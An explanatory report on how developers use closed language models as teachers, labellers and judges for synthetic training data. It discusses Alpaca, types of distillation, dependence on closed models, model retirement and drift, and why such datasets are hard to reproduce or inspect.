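# Closed language models as sources of training data: reproducibility, opacity and distillation into open models

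## What does it mean to depend on a closed model for training data?

A language model is a program that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers (billions of them in most current models) that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting each next token in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but is not very good at doing what a user asks. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on prompts paired with the answers they want. Many also add reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring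 ones more likely.

Language models now supply much of the data used to train other models. Synthetic data is training data that a model has written, rewritten, labelled or scored. The model that supplies the data is the teacher, and the model trained on it is the student. Often the teacher belongs to a company that sells access to it without releasing the model. Customers send text through an API (application programming interface), get text back, and usually pay by the token. A research group that builds its training set this way relies on a model that it cannot inspect or keep a copy of.

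How much a group can inspect a model depends on what its owner releases. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, only through its owner's service. Anybody can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, classes Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models as open-weight, and Olmo, from the research institute Ai2, and Hugging Face's SmolLM as fully open. Some models fall between these two groups. NVIDIA, for example, releases much of the data behind its Nemotron models, but not all. Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, calls weights a "shallow snapshot" of the training process, since reproducing any part of that process also requires data, code and recipes. The training data of an open-weight teacher can therefore be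 nearly as obscure as that of a closed one, but a lab that has downloaded the teacher can keep running the same model indefinitely.

### The Alpaca pipeline

Stanford Alpaca, from March 2023, is small enough to follow from end to end. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) wanted an instruction-following model that academics could afford to study. Their base model was the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, which Meta had released the month before. They lacked examples of instructions with good answers, so they generated them with text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model.

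They started from 175 pairs of instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project called self-instruct. They put examples from this seed set into a prompt, together with a list of requirements, and asked text-davinci-003 for more of the same kind. To save money they requested twenty new instructions in one go and kept a single worked instance of each, where self-instruct had made two or three. At twenty a time, the final dataset needs at least 2,600 requests. (The prompt contained a slight error, which Stanford points out in the project's code repository for the benefit of later users.)

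The result was about 52,000 examples, each with up to three fields. The instruction states a task, such as summarising an article. The input, which around 40% of the examples have, contains the article or other material the task needs. The output is the answer as text-davinci-003 wrote it. Generating the set cost less than $500, or under a cent per example.

Fine-tuning was cheaper still. The Stanford group placed each example in a fixed template and trained LLaMA to produce the output, going over the data three times in batches of 128, or about 1,200 weight updates. This took three hours on eight A100 graphics processors and would cost under $100 at most cloud providers. The five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. Taori and colleagues were surprised by the result and warned that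 their test was limited in scale and variety. Five authors judging short single exchanges cannot establish that Alpaca had matched text-davinci-003.

People wrote 175 examples and a prompt for Alpaca's training data, and a closed model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, wrote the other 52,000 or so examples. Alpaca picked up that model's style, and both gave shorter answers than ChatGPT. The data also came with OpenAI's terms of use, which were one of three reasons Alpaca's developers gave for forbidding commercial use.

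Later datasets are much larger than Alpaca. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training (the stages after pretraining), Lambert puts Alpaca at about 10 million tokens and OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset for teaching reasoning, at about 10 billion. The number of prompts grew from 52,000 to 1.2 million, but most of the growth is in length, from around 200 tokens per prompt to more than 8,000. Reasoning datasets are longer because they include reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer.

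### Two senses of distillation

People would now say that the Stanford group distilled text-davinci-003. Lambert distinguishes this looser usage from an older, technical one that goes back to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean in 2015. In the technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Suppose that midway through a sentence the teacher gives "large" a probability of 0.6 and "big" 0.3, and spreads the rest over other words. The student trains on all of these probabilities, so it learns that "big" would also have been a reasonable choice. In the looser sense, the student trains only on the text the teacher returned, such as "large", without the probabilities of the alternatives.

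People use the looser sense when they say that one company's model "distils" another's, and developers also use it in their own documents. In a model card (the fact sheet that accompanies a released model), NVIDIA describes generating synthetic data by "distilling trajectories, solutions, and translations from strong teacher models". In this report, distillation means training a student on a teacher's outputs so that it gains some of the teacher's abilities, which covers both senses. Black-box distillation uses only the text the teacher returns. White-box distillation also uses the teacher's token probabilities or internal states, so it can't be done through a service that returns only text.

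### The jobs a closed model does

A closed model can shape a dataset even when nobody distills the model. A developer may use it only to sort documents or grade answers, in which case its effect on the data differs considerably from that in Alpaca.

| Role | What the closed model returns | What stays in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Writing answers | Whole responses, often the prompts as well | Its own sentences, with their facts, mistakes and style |
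| Rewriting documents | A new version of a text from the web or another source | The source's content in the model's wording |
| Labelling | A category or a score for each item | Labels attached to text that somebody else wrote |
| Filtering | A decision to keep or drop each item | Only the items that survived, with no mark of what went |
| Ranking | A preference between two or more answers | Ordered pairs, which carry the model's taste even where the words are not its own |
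| Grading during training | A score for each attempt the student makes | Usually nothing: the score changes the student's weights and has no further use |

The lower rows are harder to detect than the upper ones, and they matter more than a reader of model cards might think. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) built an AI agent that traces such links back through papers, model cards and code. They applied it to four well-documented releases, Olmo 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, SmolLM3, and DR Tulu, a model that researches questions on the web. Of the verified links, 350 were cases where something upstream had generated, filtered or otherwise processed training data, and only 28 were cases where a model reused another model's weights.

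One of their chains shows how hard it can be to detect a model's influence on training data. SmolLM3 learned mathematics partly from FineMath, a collection of web pages selected by a small classifier. The classifier's makers had trained it on educational-value scores from Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Llama therefore influenced which pages SmolLM3 was trained on, although this process added none of Llama's text to FineMath, and SmolLM3's own card does not name Llama. Llama is an open-weight model, but a closed model's influence would be no easier to notice.

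Grading can be similarly obscure. Olmo 3's developers used Qwen3-32B, again an open-weight model, to judge the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Their paper mentions this, but only the training scripts show that Qwen3-32B judged responses to prompts with no answer that a program could check. The paper also describes the preference data, pairs of better and worse answers from which a model learns what to favour, only in general terms. File names in one script show that some of these pairs came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

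### One-time and continuing dependence

Alpaca depended on OpenAI's service only once, to generate its training examples. Stanford released the examples as one file. The closed model's influence on that file is permanent, but anybody can train on it without an OpenAI account. The project's instructions show how to do so with a different base model, Meta's OPT-6.7B.

Reinforcement learning with a closed judge creates a continuing dependence, because the student's attempts do not exist until training is under way and nobody can collect their scores in advance. *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) involves both a one-time dependence and a continuing one. The researchers trained the open-weight Qwen3-8B to search for evidence and write long research reports. They first had Google's closed Gemini-3.1-Pro produce examples of the whole process, discarded those that broke their rules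 on format or sourcing, and fine-tuned the student on the rest, a fixed dataset that could be stored. They then ran 1,400 steps of reinforcement learning with Gemini-3-flash as the judge. At every step, the training program called the judge once per question to draw up scoring criteria and once per attempt to apply them. One of the student's two search tools also relied on Gemini. Most of the researchers work at Google, but an outside group repeating the run would need access to the service throughout.

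Training that relies on a closed model can go no faster than the service responds. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a student model that learned to build interactive web pages with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra as judge, and the API's throughput was the main bottleneck in training. Judging one sample step by step took about 49,000 tokens and cost around 16 cents. The developers tried the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B as a judge on their own machines, but its scores were less faithful and the resulting student was weaker. A group also pays the API fees again each time it retrains, even if it changes only one setting. In *Writing-RL* (2025), a project on long-form writing, most of the money went into building the dataset once, but every complete training run added a small fee of about $53.50 for calls to Alibaba's Qwen-Plus.

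Developers can sometimes replace a continuing dependence on a closed model with a one-time purchase of labels. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers bought 3,766 labels from GPT-4o, covering 500 responses, for about $2.43. They used the labels to train a small scorer built on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then froze it. Later runs with the same kind of scoring criteria need no further GPT-4o calls for the reward. Student models trained with the frozen scorer reached 0.643 on a science test, against 0.594 for those whose judge was a larger Qwen model that wrote out its verdicts. The comparison did not include GPT-4o as a live judge, so it does not show how much is lost by replacing it. The researchers also still used GPT-4o to mark the final test.

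Frozen datasets have their own complication, because other people build on them. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, traced the sources of 83 popular post-training datasets and found a network of 430 datasets connected by 971 links of inheritance. Datasets made from scratch have become rare. A group can depend on a closed model that it has never called, perhaps without knowing it. DR Tulu's main paper names OpenAI models as the source of its training data. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that an appendix also mentions material from a system called ScholarQA, whose code uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default.

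### How common the practice is

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) has the broadest count, now about two years old, from an audit of more than 3,700 text datasets used for fine-tuning. Among the synthetic datasets, 15.0% came from ChatGPT with no version given, 14.4% from GPT-4, 8.3% from GPT-3 and 4.9% from GPT-3.5-Turbo. All four are OpenAI's, and they add up to 42.6% if no dataset appears under two names. The only other model in the top five was BART, an older, freely downloadable model, at 10.1%. Relative to text from encyclopaedias, the volume of synthetic text grew from less than 0.1% in 2020 to 10% by 2024.

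*Position* (2025), a position paper on language models in healthcare, provides a weaker indicator. It searched the titles and abstracts of preprints up to June 2024 for the names of specific models. Of the 6,198 papers that named one, 2,982 named only closed models, 2,283 only open ones, and 933 both, so about 63% named a closed model. Many of those papers will have only tested or discussed the model, and the figure does not directly measure how often closed models are used for training data.

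By 2026 the picture had become more mixed, at least among models that document themselves well. In the audit by Adhikesaven and colleagues, between 75% and 82% of each release's verified links led outside the organisation that made it, and the outside organisations that came up most were OpenAI and Qwen. The busiest individual models in the generating, filtering, rewriting and judging roles included these five:

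| Model | Uses | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 70 | Open-weight |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43 | Open-weight |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 36 | Open-weight |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 | Open-weight |
| GPT-4.1 | 32 | Closed |

Open-weight teachers thus fill much of the role that OpenAI's models had in the earlier audit, but developers who pride themselves on openness still documented 32 uses of a closed model behind their releases. The audit covers only what developers declared, so its counts are lower bounds. The four releases were also picked for their thorough documentation, so they are not a fair sample of the field. Developers who publish that much may also be more careful than most about which teachers they use.

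### Why practitioners do it

The best source on the reasons for the practice is an interview study, *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*. Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 29 people at 14 organisations in the United States between May and August 2024. Nineteen were building generative AI models or products, and ten specialised in responsible AI. The questions covered all generative models, not only closed ones, though the interviewees' examples include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

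Interviewees cited money and time as key factors. One could produce expert-level mathematics and science problems without recruiting mathematicians or scientists. Another, who worked on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), said a hired security expert might spend up to forty-five minutes on a single sample. An automated attacker costs little beyond setting it up and running the model. For preference data, Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs between $1 and $10 or more per prompt, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. Lambert says this saving only became practical with GPT-4-class models, because earlier ones were too unreliable to generate or supervise data.

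Other motives had less to do with price. Some interviewees needed texts that they could not otherwise get, such as legal documents or medical records. One said that a company must delete real customers' feedback after 30 days but need not delete a synthetic version, although the interviewees conceded that the law here is a grey area. Several saw synthetic data as a competitive advantage, since every developer starts from much the same web text. Several also liked the prospect of controlling what the data contained, though this did not always work. One team asked a model for prompts about different social identities and found that "all the responses were about tacos", because a single example mentioning Mexican food had slipped into the instructions and overridden the rest.

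Much depends on the teacher model, but Kapania and colleagues describe their interviewees' selection of it as ad hoc. People used whatever their organisation already had access to, or whatever had the best reputation at the time. One used GPT-3.5 to fix typos and translate, and saved a limited GPT-4 allowance for writing mathematics problems. Checking was no more systematic. Most interviewees scrolled through a sample of the output and asked themselves whether it made sense. One team relied on the generating model's own confidence in its answers, while admitting that this was circular. A few ran small studies with doctors or other experts. Several had not at first thought of a model's scores as synthetic data, or as data at all. The interviewee who worked on red-teaming said that people did not want to do the validation at the moment, "because of the urgency associated with everything".

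## Can a dataset made by a closed model be made again?

Stanford's Alpaca was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Anyone can still download the examples and fine-tune a model on them, but OpenAI has withdrawn text-davinci-003, so nobody can rerun the pipeline that produced them. Whether Alpaca counts as reproducible therefore depends on whether a later researcher wants to repeat the fine-tuning or regenerate the data.

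Retraining means fine-tuning a student model on the released dataset. Regenerating means producing the dataset again by sending the original prompts to the original teacher. Extending means getting new examples of the same kind from the same teacher, perhaps to cover another language or replace a faulty batch. Retraining may be enough to check a published score, but someone who suspects that the original dataset was unusually good by chance has to regenerate it.

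| What goes wrong | Retraining | Regenerating | Extending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider retires the teacher | Still possible | Impossible | Possible only with another teacher |
| The teacher changes under the same name | Still possible | Yields a different dataset | New examples may not match the old ones |
| Identical requests return different text | Still possible | No exact copy, though perhaps an equivalent one | Unaffected |
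| The makers kept back the prompts or settings | Still possible | Guesswork | Guesswork |
| The makers kept back the dataset | Impossible | Possible while the teacher lasts, given the prompts | Possible on the same terms |

Retraining is less safe than the table suggests. If a closed model scores the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, as Gemini-3-flash did in *RubricEM*, its retirement blocks retraining too. The same happens when the student is closed. OpenAI lets some customers fine-tune its models on its own servers, and it shuts down the fine-tuned versions together with the underlying model. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs. A group that fine-tuned GPT-4o mini this way will keep its dataset but lose the student and the means of training another like it.

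### Retirement

*Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2023) warned that providers often replaced old models, sometimes with little notice, and that nobody can evaluate a model after its provider retires it (withdraws it from service). In a 2023 notice, *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI said it would retire older models of the same type as text-davinci-003, Alpaca's teacher. That model went offline in January 2024, about ten months after Stanford released Alpaca. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) cites two researchers, Johnson and Obradovich, who could then no longer resubmit the prompts from their published study. Other people could inspect their data and code but could not repeat the process that had generated the data.

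OpenAI has now shut down GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo too. In its *Deprecation notice*, it set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0613, gpt-4-turbo and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, among others, and it kept to that date. Four days later, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI had switched off older versions of GPT-4. The website endoflife.date, which tracks when software products lose support, gives 23 October as the end of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes them.

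OpenAI's standard service no longer offers GPT-3, GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4, which together produced roughly a quarter of the synthetic datasets in the audit by Longpre and colleagues. GPT-4 supplied the scores in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories in TinyStories. For datasets credited only to "ChatGPT", nobody could tell which model to use even if OpenAI restored the old ones. In October 2026, someone on OpenAI's developer forum asked for archived outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, an earlier version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Nobody had replied by mid-November.

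In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) compared the retirement dates of language models with the publication dates of biomedical papers that used them. They used GPT-4o to identify the models from the papers' abstracts, then looked up the retirement dates of the 50 most common. This gave 8,931 mentions of a model across 5,242 papers. Commercial closed models made up 77.7% of the mentions and open-weight models 12.2%. The rest were products such as Microsoft Copilot, which have no public version history.

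In 41.6% of the mentions, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Only 2.9% of the mentions were of models already retired by then, though the share was much higher for some models. Of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

The figure of 41.6% is already too low. GPT-4o had no retirement date when Wolfrath and colleagues compiled their data, so none of its 1,318 mentions counted. OpenAI has since announced that it will shut the model down on 14 January 2027. If all of those papers appeared within two years of that date, the share would rise to about 56%. Some are older, so the true figure is between 41.6% and 56%. Wolfrath and colleagues' own extraction step used gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which is on OpenAI's shutdown list. The study shows that closed models disappear quickly by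 the standards of academic publishing, but it does not count lost datasets, because the papers applied models to biomedical tasks, which only sometimes means generating training data.

OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timetable. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. GPT-4.1 was the most used closed model in the audit by Adhikesaven and colleagues. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and will shut it down sixteen months later, on 11 December 2026. A group can finish a dataset within a notice period, but it can't use the same model to generate another batch if a reviewer asks for one a year later. Some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity, which they would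 have to arrange with OpenAI's sales team.

### Drift

A teacher model's behaviour can also change while the service keeps the same model name, which is called drift. The best-known early evidence came in 2023 from Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy on questions about whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. Anyone who labelled data with "GPT-4" that spring and summer could have used two rather different models.

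For *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti sent OpenAI's models the same prompts about the same materials for 18 months, up to December 2025. The prompts asked for each material's band gap, which helps determine how well it conducts electricity. The researchers scored each round by its root-mean-square error in electronvolts (eV), which measures the typical size of a model's mistakes and gives extra weight to large ones.

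| Model | Average error (eV) | Largest departure from that average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT model | 0.84 | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% |

GPT-4o's figure is due to a single event on 20 November 2024, when its error shifted by nearly half an electronvolt within a day. Venugopal and colleagues trace the shift to a change in OpenAI's service. They call the update undocumented, although they cite OpenAI for it, and OpenAI's list of models includes a version of GPT-4o with that date, gpt-4o-2024-11-20. Most likely, the model name they were using began to point to the new version, in which case requests for an older dated version would have been unaffected.

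Smaller changes of 9% or 13% are harder to interpret, because the models' answers vary somewhat even between identical requests on the same day and part of the difference may be noise. OpenAI states that it does not change dated versions in ways that affect their outputs. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody has yet shown how well this holds in practice. The evidence for drift is therefore much stronger for general names such as "gpt-4o" than for dated versions. Even with a dated version, a provider can alter the hidden instructions and filters around the model.

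Drift is especially a problem for anyone extending a dataset. Suppose a group generated half of its examples with GPT-4o before 20 November 2024 and half afterwards, using the same prompts and model name. A student model trained on those examples would learn from two different teacher models. Unless the group recorded the date of each example, nobody could later separate the halves or tell which one caused a problem.

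### Why temperature zero is not enough

Even a teacher model that never changes may return different text for the same prompt. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software running it picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

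In practice, running a closed model again on the same prompts often does not reproduce the dataset. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons for this, the first of which is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors keep more digits, but they perform billions of additions for every token.

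The order of those additions can change from one request to the next because of batching. To save money, a provider processes many customers' requests together, and the processor may divide up the arithmetic differently depending on the size of the batch, which a customer can't control. The resulting differences are tiny and usually harmless. But when the two most likely tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

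Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a small component routes each token to a few of many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different sub-network, which makes the discrepancy larger. In some designs, each sub-network also processes only a limited number of tokens per batch, so other people's requests can affect where a token goes.

OpenAI offers two features that partly help researchers reproduce outputs. Users can set a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but OpenAI describes the results as "(mostly) consistent". It also returns a system fingerprint, a code for the configuration that handled the request. Researchers can use the fingerprint to see that the configuration has changed, but they cannot go back to the old one.

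Small chances of a change add up quickly over a whole dataset. Suppose that a teacher had to answer Alpaca's 52,000 instructions again, and that each answer had a 99% chance of coming out exactly as before, independently of the others. About 520 answers would change. The chance that none would is 0.99 multiplied by itself 52,000 times:

0.99^52,000 ≈ 10^−227

Even if each answer had a 99.99% chance of staying the same, about five would be expected to change, and the chance of an identical dataset would be only about half a percent. For an even chance of an exact copy, each answer could have no more than about a 1 in 75,000 chance of changing. These figures assume that answers change independently, which is a simplification, since a change to the servers would probably affect many answers at once. Many dataset makers also set the temperature above zero to get more varied examples, and so give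 up any prospect of an exact copy.

### Statistical reproduction

A result can be checked by running the same procedure again and seeing whether the new dataset trains a student model about as well. This is a more useful test than whether the new dataset is an exact copy. A group would generate the dataset several times, train a student on each version and record the scores to see how much they vary by chance. A later regeneration succeeds if its student scores within that range. The group could also compare the datasets directly, for instance by answer length, topic mix or the share of errors in a sample.

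Repeated runs need not be expensive. At Alpaca's prices, five complete runs of generation and fine-tuning would have cost less than $3,000. But the runs have to take place while the teacher is available. A group that generated its dataset only once has no range to report, and it cannot produce one after the teacher is retired.

Angermeir and colleagues applied the same reasoning to published experiments in software engineering. They examined 85 papers from two leading 2024 conferences, 69 of which used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete, and they could get only five of those to run. They repeated these five up to 30 times each, within a budget of $500 per study, and checked whether the published figures fell inside the range that covered 95% of their own results. They could not fully reproduce any of the five. They reproduced most of the results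 of two, and few or none of the results of the other three.

One study had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs correctly into other languages. When Angermeir and colleagues ran the experiment again 15 times, the success rate never exceeded 56%. Another study had reported that extra information in the prompt improved a model's summaries of Python and PHP code, but in the new runs it made them worse. Neither study had recorded the exact version of the model, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one, and nobody can say how much of the difference in results is due to that choice.

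Even a successful reproduction means little if the results vary so much that failure was unlikely. In a study of security flaws in code, about two-thirds of the original figures fell within the range of the new results, but some of the ranges were very wide. Under one configuration, precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) varied from 50% to 82% over 30 runs, so almost any published figure would have fallen within that range.

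Missing code and data caused more of these failures than closed models did. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to recover. Among the 18 more promising studies, six had missing pieces, six did not specify which versions of other software they needed, and five were affected by retired models. Researchers can often rewrite a missing script or find an old software library, but Angermeir and colleagues could do nothing about a retired model. Model retirement was the only obstacle they found that was specific to commercial models.

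Formal checks by conferences offer limited protection. Half of the papers with a badge certifying that their materials were reusable no longer met the badge's requirements a year later. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes from 640 papers that a badge often shows that materials exist but does not guarantee that they run.

### When the weights survive and the service does not

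Using an open-weight model does not help much if the researcher reaches it through somebody else's servers. Between 30 May and 11 June 2026, Sarkar measured how consistently eight open-weight models could pick out the rules and conditions in a prompt. All eight ran on one commercial hosting service, which withdrew four of them on 15 July. By 17 August, ten of the fifteen models named in the study were gone.

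This loss differs from the loss of text-davinci-003 because the weights still exist. A researcher with suitable hardware can download Google's Gemma 3 12B, one of the four, and send it the same prompts. But the particular installation that answered Sarkar is gone. Hosts choose their own software and often store weights at reduced precision to save memory, and either can alter the output. Sarkar also could not confirm that the weights behind each name were the expected ones. The case covers one host over one summer, so it is weak evidence of how often other hosts withdraw models.

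An early version of Sarkar's study concluded that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible for this task. Sarkar later suspected that the study's own software had caused the error, because it stopped waiting after 60 seconds and recorded slow answers as failed connections. By then the host had retired the models, so Sarkar could withdraw the claim but could not establish what had gone wrong. The rest of the analysis was easier to check because Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and could recalculate results from them. Sarkar estimated that half of the paper would have been impossible to check from summary tables alone.

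### What researchers can record and keep

The guidelines by Baltes and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, give the most detailed advice on this subject. They require researchers to report the exact version of a model, the settings they chose and the date on which they ran it. Wolfrath and colleagues ask the same of medical journals, and compare writing "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" rather than "GPT-4o" to reporting a drug's lot number. When a dataset takes weeks to generate, it makes sense to record the version and date beside each example. Such a record takes little effort and would have helped with several of the failed reproductions in software engineering, but it cannot make a retired model available again.

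The guidelines also require researchers to publish all of their prompts, except for confidential material. Exact formatting matters because, according to research cited by Baltes and colleagues, a prompt's layout alone can shift a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. For example, Stanford disclosed the slight error in Alpaca's prompt, and anyone who silently corrected it would be running a different procedure. A later group that has the prompts can extend a dataset using a new teacher, but it should expect the new examples to differ from the old ones.

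Raw outputs deserve more weight than the guidelines give them. Baltes and colleagues recommend publishing full logs of prompts and responses but do not require it in most cases. Sarkar advises treating the raw outputs of any hosted model as the main product of the research. Keeping them also matters for synthetic data because a released dataset usually contains only the answers that passed the filter. If its makers also release the rejected answers, other people can check the filter, try a stricter or looser one and build a different dataset from the same outputs without using the teacher. They still cannot find out how the teacher would have answered a new question, and some logs contain private or confidential text that nobody can publish.

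Statistical reproduction needs a range of results, which comes from generating the data several times. Baltes and colleagues recommend repeating experiments, reporting how the results are distributed and justifying the number of repeats. Every run adds to the cost, and some experiments in the software engineering papers cost up to $600 a time. Repeats made in a single week measure only that week's variation, so a group that wants to detect drift has to send a fixed set of test prompts at intervals for as long as it is collecting data.

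Another recommendation is to run part of the work with an open model as well. For a synthetic dataset, this could mean generating a parallel sample with an open-weight teacher and training a second student on it. If both students show the same effect, the finding does not depend on a model that will soon be unavailable. If only the closed teacher's student shows it, readers know which part of the result they won't be able to check. Baltes and colleagues acknowledge that open models often score lower than the best closed ones and require expensive hardware and some technical skill.

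Wolfrath and colleagues also propose that researchers archive a model's weights alongside the paper, which they can do only if they have the weights. Baltes and colleagues show that a reader then needs only the model's name, its numerical precision and a checksum (a short code that confirms the file is the right one) to start the same model with a single command. Archived weights make it possible again to regenerate and extend a dataset, although the output can still vary between runs, even at temperature zero and with a fixed seed.

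Researchers can lose the reproducibility that open weights offer if, for convenience, they run the models through someone else's service. Hung (2026) chose four open-weight models for *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* so that others could replicate the work, but reached all of them through hosted services. Some early requests for one model went to a different host from the rest. Another model ran at reduced precision, and Hung requested a third as "mistral-large-latest", a name that points to whichever version is newest at the time. Hung recorded all of this, so a later researcher can download the right weights, but would still have to guess at parts of the set-up that produced the original answers.

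## What can researchers not find out about a closed teacher?

Researchers can save every prompt they send to a closed teacher and every answer they get back, and still not know how the service produced the answers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems this causes. The versioning problem is that a model's name may not refer to one stable model, because models can drift or be retired. The credit assignment problem is that a service usually contains more than a language model, so outsiders can't tell which part caused a result. For example, a model connected to a calculator does arithmetic better than the same model alone. The information restriction problem is that the service returns little besides text, while many research questions require the model's probabilities or internal states.

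How much these problems matter depends on what a researcher wants to establish. The middle columns of this table give Michaelov and colleagues' verdicts. The last column is an inference from their framework, because they do not discuss generating training data.

| Research aim | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? | Equivalent in data generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing that something is possible | Yes | Yes | A student trained on this dataset can reach a certain score |
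| Generating solutions that can be verified | Yes | Yes | Producing programs that pass tests |
| Evaluating a model | Only in principle, with stable versions | Yes | Measuring how often the teacher mislabels text |
| Comparing models | Only in principle, if credit assignment is also solved | Yes | Showing that one teacher writes better training data than another |
| Explaining a model from its behaviour | Only in principle, if all three problems are solved | Yes | Explaining from the outputs why a teacher's data work |
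| Explaining a model from its internals | No | Sometimes, though it may take training data or code | Tracing a habit in the data to its origin in the teacher |

The first two rows cover a good deal of practical work. If a program can check each solution to an equation, a correct solution is useful whatever produced it. More general claims are harder to support. If students trained on Claude's answers do better than students trained on GPT's, the experiment can't show whether the cause is the models or the instructions and filters around them, because it compares each service as a whole.

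Michaelov and colleagues advise against choosing a closed model over an open-weight one on reported performance alone. That seems too strict for someone who only wants a good dataset. A group can train a small student on a sample from each candidate teacher and keep the sample that works best, without knowing why. The advice applies fully once the group publishes a claim about the teachers.

### Hidden parts of the service

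The teacher's own training data are the largest unknown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes them in a few sentences, as a proprietary mix of public web material, public and private datasets, and "synthetic data generated by other models", but does not name those models. A student trained on Fable's answers therefore has indirect teachers that outsiders can't identify, and an audit like that of Adhikesaven and colleagues would have to stop at Fable. Lee argues in *Synthetic Data and the Future of AI* (2025) that training on data of unknown content and origin makes AI systems even harder to interpret.

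Before a request reaches the model, the provider may add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user often can't see. According to Michaelov and colleagues, the great majority of closed chat products have a hidden one, and Claude is among the few whose provider publishes any of it. If the provider's hidden instructions are to keep answers short or add safety warnings, the whole dataset may reflect them, and the student will learn to write the same way. The dataset's makers would probably attribute this to the teacher's training.

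Providers also choose the temperature and other settings for picking tokens, such as the presence penalty, which makes any token that has already appeared less likely to appear again. *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents a method for checking API services, found that one model's developer applied a presence penalty of about 1.5 on its own service. A teacher with this setting may use a synonym where it would otherwise have repeated a technical term, and a student could learn to do the same. The paper also classified 36 commercial services that host two open-weight models. Ten of the services used heavily compressed weights, documented that they add their own system prompt, or ignored the temperature the customer requested.

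Filters can block or change an answer after the model has written it, and providers seldom document them. They probably affect a dataset mainly by leaving out material. A set of chemistry questions might lack whole topics, and nobody would notice unless the researchers had counted refusals by topic.

Most closed services also withhold token probabilities. Some return the probabilities of the text they generated, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now old, that lets users look up the probabilities of tokens they choose. One of their examples is a sentence about a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. A researcher might want to know whether the model assigns a higher probability to "leaves", which is unusual but possible, than to "water", which is impossible, but cannot tell from the model's top answer.

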